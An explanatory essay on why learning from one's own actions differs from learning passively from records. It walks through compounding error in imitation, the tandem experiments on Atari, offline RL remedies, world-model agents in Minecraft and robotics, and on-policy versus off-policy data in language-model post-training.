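By 2025, offline reinforcement learning was a working technique, but more data did not reliably make it better at long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested offline algorithms on difficult simulated tasks with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many algorithms stopped improving well short of the best possible performance. The paper attributed this mainly to the length of the tasks, because errors accumulate when an algorithm bootstraps over many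 steps. Performance improved substantially when the algorithms bootstrapped over fewer steps, for instance by updating estimates over several steps at once. The theoretical results are also most discouraging for long tasks, although these experiments used ordinary simulated robots instead of worlds designed to defeat a learner.

### Copying an expert

If the archive does not include rewards, the robot can still imitate the couriers. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict which action a courier took in each recorded state.

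Imitation has a difficulty of its own, which is that small mistakes can lead to larger ones. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which can cost between 0 and 1, and the robot disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε in the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the robot is in the same states as the expert would be. The chance that it makes a mistake at some point is therefore at most Tε. After that, it may be somewhere that the expert never went, such as behind the bins in the loading bay, and it may do everything wrong until the end. That costs at most T, so

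extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. This worst case occurs when all the risk falls on the first step, which then has a 10% chance of ruining the entire task. If the risk is the same at every step, the figure is about 5, because later mistakes have less time to do damage. Either way, doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to prevent this.

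1. The expert performs the task, and the robot trains on the record.
2. The robot performs the task with its current policy. In early rounds the expert may control some of the steps, so that the robot does not waste time in hopeless situations.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each state that the robot visited.
4. The robot adds these answers to all its earlier data, trains again, and returns to step 2.

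If the robot keeps getting stuck behind the bins, its training data will soon include many examples of how to get out. After enough rounds, the person running the process picks the policy that performs best in a test.

The bound now depends on the robot's error rate in the states that it visits itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the robot controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the robot one more step makes a difference only if it disagrees with the expert there, and then costs at most u. Adding up all T steps gives

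extra cost ≤ uTε

With u = 1, an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve in the robot's own states than in the expert's, which are more familiar and change less from one round to the next. The improvement also depends on mistakes being recoverable. A robot that passes a planter on the wrong side loses a few seconds, but if it drives down a flight of stairs, even an expert can't complete the delivery. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

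With DAgger, the robot is an active learner only in that its actions determine which states the expert gives it answers about. It receives no rewards and does not learn from the consequences of its actions. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. However, DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and can judge situations they would never have got into themselves.

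### Does the error have to grow so fast?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that passive imitation's apparent disadvantage at long tasks was partly a result of how theorists had analysed the problem. For more than a decade, the two bounds had seemed to show that this disadvantage was inherent. The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given, whereas the paper analysed how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

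They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how improbable it makes the expert's actions and is already the standard choice in practice. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner is choosing among a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, and apart from a constant, the loss compared with the expert is at most

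R × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates and R is the most reward that an episode can provide. The length of the task does not appear except through R. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

A simplified version of the argument considers entire trips instead of individual steps. The learner can rule out any candidate policy that disagrees with the expert anywhere in a recorded trip. After n trips, any remaining candidate probably makes a mistake in no more than about log|Π| / n of all trips. Even if one mistake ruins the whole trip, the loss on that trip is at most R, so the average loss is at most about R log|Π| / n. For example, if log|Π| is 10, R is 100, and there are 10,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the new bound is 100 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.1. With the same numbers,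 the older analysis gives an error rate of 0.001 per step and a bound of 10.

Foster, Block and Misra also proved that an online method such as DAgger can't improve on this in general without further assumptions about the candidate policies. They tested the theory on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the rewards so that longer episodes were not worth more. The gap between the imitator and the expert did not grow with the length of the task, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Simplified experiments with text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

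The new bound has conditions that real tasks may not meet. The learner must use the same policy throughout the task. If it learns a separate rule for every step, a mistake at one step gives no information about the others, and the loss can again grow with the square of the task's length. The loss can also grow this fast if the expert sometimes acts at random, unless mistakes are recoverable or a similar condition holds. Finally, the candidate policies must include the expert's, which is doubtful when, for example, a wheeled robot imitates a courier who takes the stairs.

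Engineers have repeatedly found that imitators trained only on records can be unstable, and that online methods, which ask an expert during training, can help. Foster, Block and Misra think both effects are probably real, but that compounding error does not fully explain them. They suggest that an online learner may instead benefit because it can explore, or because the expert's answers let it use a simpler policy than it would need to copy the expert from a record.

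## Why can a passive network fail on the data that taught an active one?

Offline learning can work well outside the theorists' worst cases, as it did for the agents trained on complete Atari logs. A stricter test gives two networks exactly the same experience but lets only one of them choose it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, compared active and passive learning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents with the same actor-critic algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. It also did badly when it learned from a million varied steps by a noisy agent, or from a million steps by a trained expert. With the expert's data, it soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took.

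### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this comparison systematically in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled their study on the kitten carousel and named it after a tandem bicycle, on which both riders follow the same route but only the front one steers. Unlike the carried kitten, the passive network received a full record of states, actions and rewards.

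Both networks used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network takes the screen as input and estimates the value of every available action. The active network usually played the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. A replay buffer stored its most recent million steps, and both networks trained on the same small batches from that buffer in the same order. They had the same architecture and learning rule, but different random starting weights. The active network played 200 million steps of each game, and the researchers tested both networks after every million.

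Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from the data that was teaching the active network to play. Ostrovski and colleagues show the gap as learning curves and do not summarize its size in one number. They found the same effect in simpler games, in standard control problems and with a different type of agent.

After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across the 57 games. Some of these disagreements are harmless, since in a game like Pong many actions make no lasting difference. The networks' value estimates tended to be similar for actions the active network usually chose and to differ more for other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew as training continued.

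### A mistake that nobody tests

Suppose an active delivery robot visits a junction 1,000 times, and each time it can take a footpath, a road or a courtyard. It takes the route it rates highest 97% of the time and picks a route at random the other 3%. A second, passive robot learns from the same 1,000 visits.

| Route | Actual return | Times taken | Active robot's estimate | Passive robot's estimate |
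|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 0.80 | 980 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Road | 0.50 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Courtyard | 0.20 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The passive robot's estimates are off by only 0.007 on average over the 1,000 visits. But when it drives for itself, it chooses the courtyard every time and gets 0.20 instead of 0.80.

The active robot's estimates are wrong too, but its errors do not change its choice. If it had valued the courtyard at 0.85, it would have gone there and got 0.20. With a step size of 0.1, that trip would have lowered its estimate to 0.785, and it would have gone back to the footpath. Acting therefore tests the overestimates that change what the agent does. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the agent avoids the actions it underrates and tries them only by chance. The active robot's trips test its own overestimates, but the passive robot has different ones because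 it started with different weights.

If the passive robot kept a separate estimate for each route, the ten recorded trips through the courtyard would lower the courtyard's value from 0.85 to about 0.43, well below the footpath's. But a neural network uses the same connections for all its estimates, so each of the 980 updates for the footpath can also change its estimate for the courtyard. If the network treats the two routes as similar, the footpath's updates can outweigh the courtyard's however long training lasts.

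At a single junction, the passive network can make only one bad choice. In a game, a bad choice also leads to states that the active network seldom visits, where the passive network's estimates are even less reliable.

### Ruling out other causes

Bootstrapping was a plausible cause, because it can spread an error from one state to another. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by having the passive network use the active network's estimates as its targets. Both networks then received the same inputs and targets, and differed only in their starting weights and in which of them was acting. This stopped the passive network from overestimating values relative to the active one, but it closed only a small part of the performance gap. The passive network still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but does not cause it. Even a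 network that does not overestimate values in general can choose badly if it ranks one wrong action first.

The researchers also changed other parts of the experiment.

| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| The active network plays more random actions | Narrows substantially |
| The game sometimes ignores the chosen action and repeats the last one | Little change |
| The passive network learns from a larger replay buffer | Narrows somewhat, but mostly appears later |
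| The passive network makes more updates for each update of the active one | Widens |
| Both networks use a better optimiser | Little change, though both play better |
| The passive network copies the active network's estimates for every action | Narrows greatly, and closes in some games |
| The passive network shares all the active network's layers except the last | Closes |

The first two rows show that the kind of randomness matters. When the active network plays at random, its record includes actions it would otherwise avoid. Randomness in the game also adds variety, but it doesn't add those actions. The fourth row rules out too little training as the cause of the failure. Copying every estimate helps because it gives the passive network values for actions that the active network rarely takes, and the record of rewards has little information about those actions.

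The last row suggests that the gap depends on how neural networks generalise. Most of a network's layers turn the screen into features, and the last layer combines these into values. When the passive network used the active network's features and learned only how to combine them, it performed as well as the active one. The evidence on network width and depth is less clear, because the paper's main text reports a smaller gap in wider networks and a larger gap in deeper ones, while its appendix reports the opposite.

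### A trained network that gets worse

The two networks' different starting weights could still have explained the gap. To rule this out, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network normally for part of the usual period and then copied it. They froze the original, which kept playing without learning, and trained the copy on the data from that play. The copy therefore started with the same policy that generated its data, and that policy already played well.

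The copy soon performed very poorly in all but the easiest games. When the researchers froze the replay buffer instead, the copy's performance declined more slowly, probably because the buffer held data from many successive versions of the network and so covered more actions.

They then replaced Q-learning with simpler methods. Sarsa led to the same collapse. So did plain regression, even though the network's predictions became accurate on the data. In regression, the network only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, without bootstrapping or using the highest estimate as a target. A network trained from random weights on the same regression task also learned to predict well, but it never played better than chance.

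In theory, an agent that knows the exact values of a policy can do at least as well as that policy by always taking the action with the highest value. The agent needs accurate values for every action it might choose. Regression made the estimates accurate for the actions in the record, but choosing the highest estimate favours any rare action whose value the network overestimates.

The passive network failed because it had no way to detect when it had generalised wrongly to actions that the record seldom included. Misplaced credit does not explain the failure, since each recorded reward followed the action listed with it and no hidden cause influenced the active network's choices. Ostrovski and colleagues go further and propose, as a working conjecture, that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless the method has strong safeguards.

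### How much of its own experience does a network need?

A passive network can recover when only part of its training data comes from its own play. In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues let both networks play and store their own steps, and trained the formerly passive one on a mixture of the two sets. The gap between the networks shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of that mixture came from the formerly passive network's own play, and disappeared at 50%.

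Other work suggests that the percentage alone is a poor guide. Some agents explore as an ensemble, a group of networks that take turns playing and learn from all the data the group produces. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Each member produced about a tenth of the shared data. In most of the games and three of the robot tasks, individual members performed worse than a single network that generated the same total amount of data alone. Earlier researchers often missed this because they reported only the group's performance when its members voted on each action, and voting made up for much of the loss.

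To check the cause, Lin and colleagues trained a tandem of two networks on the same batches, with one playing 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The network that played less did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the gap between ensemble members and a single network. Games with a large gap in one comparison also tended to have a large gap in the other.

This does not contradict the finding that 10% was enough to help substantially, because the two experiments tested different things. In Ostrovski and colleagues' test, the network played as much as its partner, but its own play made up only 10% of its training batches. In Lin and colleagues' tandem, the network played only a tenth of the episodes. Lin and colleagues also tried drawing at least half of each ensemble member's training data from its own play, without letting it play more. This did not help, so repeating a small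 amount of a network's own experience evidently does not make up for having so little of it.

Although the ensemble's members learned from a wider range of other policies, they did better than the network that played 10% of the episodes. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage probably helped. Making the members more alike improved them individually but made voting less useful. Training each network to also predict the values that the other members assign worked better. This was an extra task that did not directly affect the network's choices. On a simulated humanoid, with a small replay buffer, it cut the gap between ensemble members and a single agent from about 3,000 points to about 500.

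### Does a world model help?

A world model can learn from anyone's actions, which might let it avoid the problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. Their 31 tasks included simulated walking, handling objects with a robot arm, and simple games.

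One experiment compared three agents. The active agent collected its own data over a million steps. The tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent had the active agent's complete record from the start, including its most successful attempts. The tandem and passive agents generally did worse than the active one, although the passive agent sometimes learned faster at first and did as well in a few tasks.

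Untested mistakes also affect planning with a world model. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, a policy trained on its predictions learns to go there. An active agent then goes there in the real environment, and the result corrects the model, but an offline agent keeps training on the false prediction.

Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a maze in which the agent moves a ball to a goal. Only the active agent solved it. The places along its final route had typically appeared in the record about 650 times, compared with about 55 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. At one point, the passive agent's model showed the ball near the goal when the ball was in an unfamiliar part of the maze. In such places the model's errors lead to bad actions, which can take the agent to even less familiar places.

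The world model was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training, it almost caught up on a task in which a one-legged robot hops, but remained far behind on another with a four-legged robot. A model trained on another agent's experience may still be inaccurate in places the tandem agent's own policy would visit.

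### Which data help

Chen and colleagues found that a passive agent trained only on the second half of the active agent's record, when the active agent was already skilled, did worse than one trained on the whole record. Skilled attempts are repetitive, so they contain little information about what to do after a mistake.

Exploratory data worked better. The researchers had an agent ignore the task and seek out situations where several models' predictions of what would happen next differed. Passive agents trained on this data generally did better at the task than the agent that had collected it. In some tasks they also matched an agent that had learned online with the task's own rewards. On hard tasks, such as running on four legs or picking up and placing an object, purely exploratory data contained too little relevant information. Rewarding the collecting agent for both exploration and success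 helped, but the best balance varied by task.

The other remedy was to let the passive agent act part of the time. Adding its own steps at regular intervals, up to 10% of the size of the original record, generally raised its performance to the active agent's level. With only 1%, results fluctuated widely, and in some tasks the agent did worse than with none of its own steps.

A more data-efficient method let the agent act only when its model seemed unreliable. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran four test episodes and compared the model's error on them with its error on the stored data. If the test error was more than 1.35 times the error on the stored data, the agent collected another 2,000 steps for training. This recovered the active agent's performance with added data averaging 5.67% of the original record, ranging from none in two tasks to about 20% in one.

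That average understates how much the agent had to act. The 5.67% excludes the four test episodes run every 5,000 steps, which come to about 800 over a million steps. The agent did not train on those episodes, but the researchers used them to tell when it needed new experience. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on these tests and that a check using only the record would be better.

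### How far offline methods solve the problem

The tandem and DreamerV3 experiments did not use algorithms that penalise or exclude actions missing from the record. Methods designed for offline learning do much better. After their original finding, Fujimoto and colleagues developed one such method, called BCQ. One network learns which actions are typical of the record in each state and proposes several, and another picks the one with the highest estimated value. In the robot example, a strict version would leave out the courtyard, so the courtyard's inflated estimate would do no harm. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simplified version never does worse than the policy that produced the data if the environment is deterministic, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, and it starts in a recorded state.

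This protection limits what the agent can learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari data collected by a single partly trained policy. Standard algorithms performed poorly, and even most methods designed for fixed data failed to beat the policy that collected it. BCQ matched or exceeded a version of that policy without its random actions, but the paper likens BCQ's behaviour to robust imitation.

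A different approach changes how the network generalises. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studies why value estimates sometimes grow without limit. Suppose an update raises the estimate for a recorded action by 0.10. Because the network generalises, the same update may raise the estimate for the best-looking next action by 0.12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target then rises by about 0.119. The estimate is now further below its target, so the next update is larger, and the cycle continues. The researchers could detect this process early, and in one run they used steps 450 to 500 to correctly predict that training would break down at step 605.

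Yue and colleagues used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer so that changing the estimated value of one action has less effect on the estimates for very different actions. This prevented runaway estimates without forcing the agent to stay close to the recorded policy, a restriction they argue can hurt performance and needs separate tuning for each task. Their method worked even with 1% of the usual data, where earlier methods failed. But runaway estimates affected only about 12 of the 57 games in the tandem experiment, and the passive network also failed without them, so layer normalisation alone may not make it perform as well as the active one.

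All these experiments used small networks that started with random weights and learned one task at a time. Chen and colleagues' agents had 18 million adjustable connections each. A network that already has useful features may generalise better from the same record, as the passive network did when it shared all but the last of its partner's layers. But the shared features came from an active learner playing the same game, so the result does not show whether passively learned features would work as well.

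## What have large models learned without acting, and what does acting add?

Unlike the passive networks in the tandem experiment, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts by training on a huge collection of text that people wrote. During this stage, called pretraining, it takes no actions in the world and gets no feedback on anything it has done. It learns by observing, from a far larger archive than the couriers could have left.

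### What a collection of text records

In pretraining, the model is given the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each update makes the token that the writer chose more probable. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes language models in reinforcement learning terms, where the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete passage is a trajectory. In these terms, pretraining is behaviour cloning in which the model learns to imitate every writer in the training data, without rewards to indicate which ones are worth imitating.

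The same text is a richer source of knowledge about the world, and it includes the experiments in scientific papers that Lampinen and colleagues pointed to. The history of a software project shows each change and often whether the tests passed afterwards. A forum thread about a broken boiler may describe four attempted repairs and the result of each. But people write up successes more readily than failures, and they seldom write down practical skills such as how hard to grip a cup.

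Learning by observing is also easier with text because a model never has to experiment to find out what its actions do. When it picks a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. A robot has to learn what its movements do, so control is a harder test of how much can be learned by observing.

### Diamonds from recorded play

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this from a fixed record of 2,541 hours of play by human contractors, without letting it play the game during training. The record contained the video, every mouse and keyboard action,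 and notes of events such as obtaining an item.

Training had three stages.

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. A policy learned to predict the players' actions, and a reward model learned to predict when a player would complete a task.
3. The policy practised inside the world model and learned by reinforcement from the predicted rewards. A penalty kept it close to the policy from the second stage.

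In the third stage, the agent acted only within its own predictions. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 real games of an hour each.

| Agent | What it learned from | Items obtained, by share of games |
|---|---|---|
| VPT, an earlier offline agent | 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, with actions that a program had inferred | Sticks, 53% |
| Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, then trained to copy the players | The contractors' record | Iron pickaxe, 11% |
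| Dreamer 4 | The contractors' record | Stone pickaxe, over 90%; iron pickaxe, 29%; diamond, 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in about seven of 1,000 games. Practice in imagination raised success rates most for the hardest items and also made the agent faster.

Two details of the training guard against mistakes like those of the self-deluding learner with its two boxes. The policy copied only stretches of play in which somebody completed a task, but the world model trained on an even sample of the whole record. A world model trained mostly on successes would have predicted success too readily. The researchers also prevented the world model from using information about the agent's task, so that its predictions depended on the agent's actions rather than its goal.

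People also did part of the credit assignment. The researchers defined 20 tasks and, during the test, used a fixed list of prompts to direct the agent through them. This divided a problem of 24,000 actions into subgoals, much as Minsky had recommended. The result shows that an agent can improve on recorded play without practicing in the game. It does not show that the agent could have worked out for itself which steps lead to a diamond.

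An earlier version of Dreamer learned without human play. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds by trial and error within 100 million steps in the game. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Trial and error on that scale is practical in a game, but Hafner and colleagues chose the offline version because letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is slow and often unsafe.

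The diamond agent had action labels for all 2,541 hours of video. To test how many labels the world model needs, Hafner and colleagues separately trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only part, then measured how accurately it predicted the effects of actions in new videos. They scaled the scores so that a model with no action labels gets 0% and one with all of them gets 100%. With 10 hours of labels, the model scored 53% on one measure of image quality and 75% on another. With 100 hours, about 4% of the video, it scored 85% and 100%. When the labels covered only the game's ordinary landscapes, the model still scored 76% and 80% in two other regions, with different scenery and materials, that it had seen only in unlabelled video. The test measured only prediction, and the researchers did not train a diamond agent on so few labels.

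### A robot trained mostly on video

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used even less action data for *V-JEPA 2*, and tested it on real robot arms. The model first learned from a million still images and more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. The researchers hid parts of each video and trained the model to predict a learned summary of the hidden parts instead of their exact pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

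The researchers then froze this model and trained a second network on top of it. The second network learned to predict the summary of the next image from the current image, the position of a robot arm and a movement command. It was trained on less than 62 hours of short clips of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The clips included failures, and no labels showed which ones had succeeded or what the operator was trying to do. The first model had been trained on at least 16,000 hours of other video for every hour of robot data.

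A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of candidate movements, makes the one that should bring the scene closest to the picture, then observes the scene again and repeats. The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained by behaviour cloning.

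| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it in place | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it in place | 65% | 10% |

Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot trajectories before further training on the collection that the 62 hours came from, so V-JEPA 2's advantage did not come from having more robot data. It could have come from the video, or from planning each movement instead of copying one. A third system, Cosmos, shows that a large amount of video is not enough by itself. It had trained on 20 million hours of video, and the researchers adapted it to the same robot data and planned with it in a similar way, but it never put a cup or a box in place in ten trials.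 Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates.

People did some of the work here too. For tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it in place, they gave the system pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the system has to infer from the image which way its commands will move the arm. Assran and colleagues add that the system becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts, which limits it to short tasks.

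In the 62 hours of robot clips, people operated the same model of arm, producing a record that linked commands to changes in view. The carried kitten had no such record. If this is what a learner lacks when it only watches, one that has already watched enough may need surprisingly little of it.

### Who writes the training text

After pretraining, developers train a language model further so that it follows instructions, solves problems and behaves as they want. The methods differ in who writes the text that the model learns from, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) organises its survey of the field by this difference. Text from other sources can contain examples of behaviour that the model would rarely produce itself, while the model's own text shows what it does in the situations it gets into.

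| Method | Who writes the text | What feedback the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | None; training makes every token in the text more probable |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | A score for each answer |
| Offline distillation | A stronger "teacher" model | The teacher's tokens, or its probabilities for each token |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probabilities for each next token |

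Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have similar formulas. For a question x and an answer y, they minimise

supervised: −E_{y from others} [ log π(y | x) ]

reinforcement: −E_{y from π} [ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ]

where π is the model and A(x, y) is the answer's reward compared with the rewards of the model's other answers to the same question. The second formula gives the policy gradient with a baseline. It differs from the first in who wrote the answer and in having a weight, which is negative for poor answers.

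On-policy distillation closely resembles DAgger, in which a robot acts and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. Suppose a small model learning algebra often drops a minus sign in its third line. The teacher's solutions never contain that mistake, so they don't show what to do after making it. When the small model writes the solution instead, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line can favour going back to check the third. This addresses compounding error, but it requires generating new text throughout training.

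*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asks whether a fixed record can do the same job. The method keeps the teacher's solutions but gives each token the weight

student's probability / (student's probability + teacher's probability)

If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, the token's weight is 0.1. If the student gives it 0.6, the weight is 0.4. The student therefore learns mainly from the parts of the teacher's solutions that it might have written. The weights stay between 0 and 1, which avoids the instability of ordinary importance weighting.

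In the main experiment, a student model with 3 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 7 billion. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the student scored 60.2% before training, when given instructions on how to reason. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions gave a lower score, 58.0%. Fine-tuning with the weights gave 62.6%, almost the same as the 62.8% from a method that had the student write new solutions during training. The student that wrote its own solutions scored one to three points higher than the one fine-tuned with the weights on two harder sets of problems, and lower on a third.

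### Forgetting

Models often lose old abilities when they train on a new task, and training on data they generate themselves seems to reduce this forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with supervised fine-tuning and dozens with reinforcement learning, using the same questions for both. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense and programming, and the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

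At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities than the fine-tuned models did. The reinforcement learning models' scores on the old tasks hardly changed as they improved on the new one, while the fine-tuned models lost old abilities as they improved, most sharply in mathematics.

The researchers traced this to how far each method moved the model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they separate:

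KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to one correct answer, 0.2 to another correct answer and 0.2 to a wrong one. Ideal reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Fine-tuning on the answers of a teacher who always writes the second correct answer moves the model towards giving that answer every time. Both models end up always correct, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original.

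They tested the connection with forgetting in a small network that had learned to sort images of digits into odd and even and to recognise clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. In the language models it accounted for 71%. KL divergence predicted forgetting best when measured from the original model to the new one, the reverse of the direction in the theorem. The theorem's direction did almost as well in the small network, accounting for 93%.

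Two further tests help to separate the effect of acting from the effects of things that usually accompany it. In one, the researchers trained the language model on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and in each pair only one method also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own answers changed it less and preserved more of its earlier abilities. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

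In the other test, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for the digits would keep the small network closest to its original state, and fine-tuned it on those. The network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement matched the original reinforcement result. A suitable record can therefore protect old abilities as well as a model's own practice does. Practice is a convenient way to get such a record, because a model's own answers are always close to what it already does. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, and they did not test the largest models.

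### How fresh the data must be

A model's own answers become outdated as it learns. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. The model writes several solutions to each problem, is fine-tuned on those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and then repeats the process. This shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's average solution from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, while its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 72.8%.

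They then compared this with a version that refreshed its data less often. In each of seven rounds, the model wrote enough solutions for 50 training steps and trained on them before writing more. The filters and the number of problems were the same. In this version, solutions became only modestly shorter and accuracy fell substantially. The model wrote all the data in both versions, so the comparison doesn't test text by other authors, though it is often described as on-policy against off-policy. It shows that solutions can go out of date within 50 steps, at least when training changes a model's habits this quickly.

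The same researchers found that small changes in how the model samples its solutions can also disrupt training. When they made it favour its most probable tokens more strongly than usual, its solutions became too short and its accuracy fell. When they made it choose more randomly, training did not stabilise. Even data that the model generates itself can therefore misrepresent its policy.

Fresh data did not help in a multilingual experiment. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used two models, of 3 and 9 billion parameters, and seven European languages. For each of 20,000 prompts in each language, a model wrote 64 responses and a separate reward model scored them. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the best response to a clearly worse one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a further reward model. For comparison, they fine-tuned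 the same models on existing responses translated into each language.

Fine-tuning on the translations lowered a model's average score on a set of language tests by as much as 11.3 points. DPO on the model's own responses lowered it by at most 1.3 points and raised it by up to 3.6. Responses from other models helped less. But having the model write new responses during training was no better than using the ones it had written at the start. DPO changed these models much less than the previous experiment changed its models' reasoning, so their old responses may have stayed representative for longer.

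It is unclear how much of the difference comes from who wrote the text. The smaller model still lost up to 10.5 points when it was fine-tuned only on its own best responses, so a model can forget a lot even when it wrote all its training text. The step size was also 40 times larger for fine-tuning than for DPO, which alone could make a model forget more. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure, including the preference pairs and small steps, than for self-generated text alone.

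### When others' text works better

A model learns little from its own answers if none of them are good. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave three models up to two rounds of DPO. In each round, a model learned either from pairs of its own answers or from an existing collection of pairs written by other models. The same reward model chose the better answer in every pair. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a set of reference answers, after adjusting for length.

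| Training | Llama-3 (8 billion) | Zephyr (7 billion) | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Others' responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Others' responses twice | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Others' responses, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive training of this kind, gained about three times as much from its own responses as from others'. Two rounds of training on its own responses brought it to 44.5%, the best result for any model. Zephyr at first gained more than twice as much from others' responses as from its own, and did best when it then switched to its own. Phi-2 barely improved with others' responses and got worse with its own.

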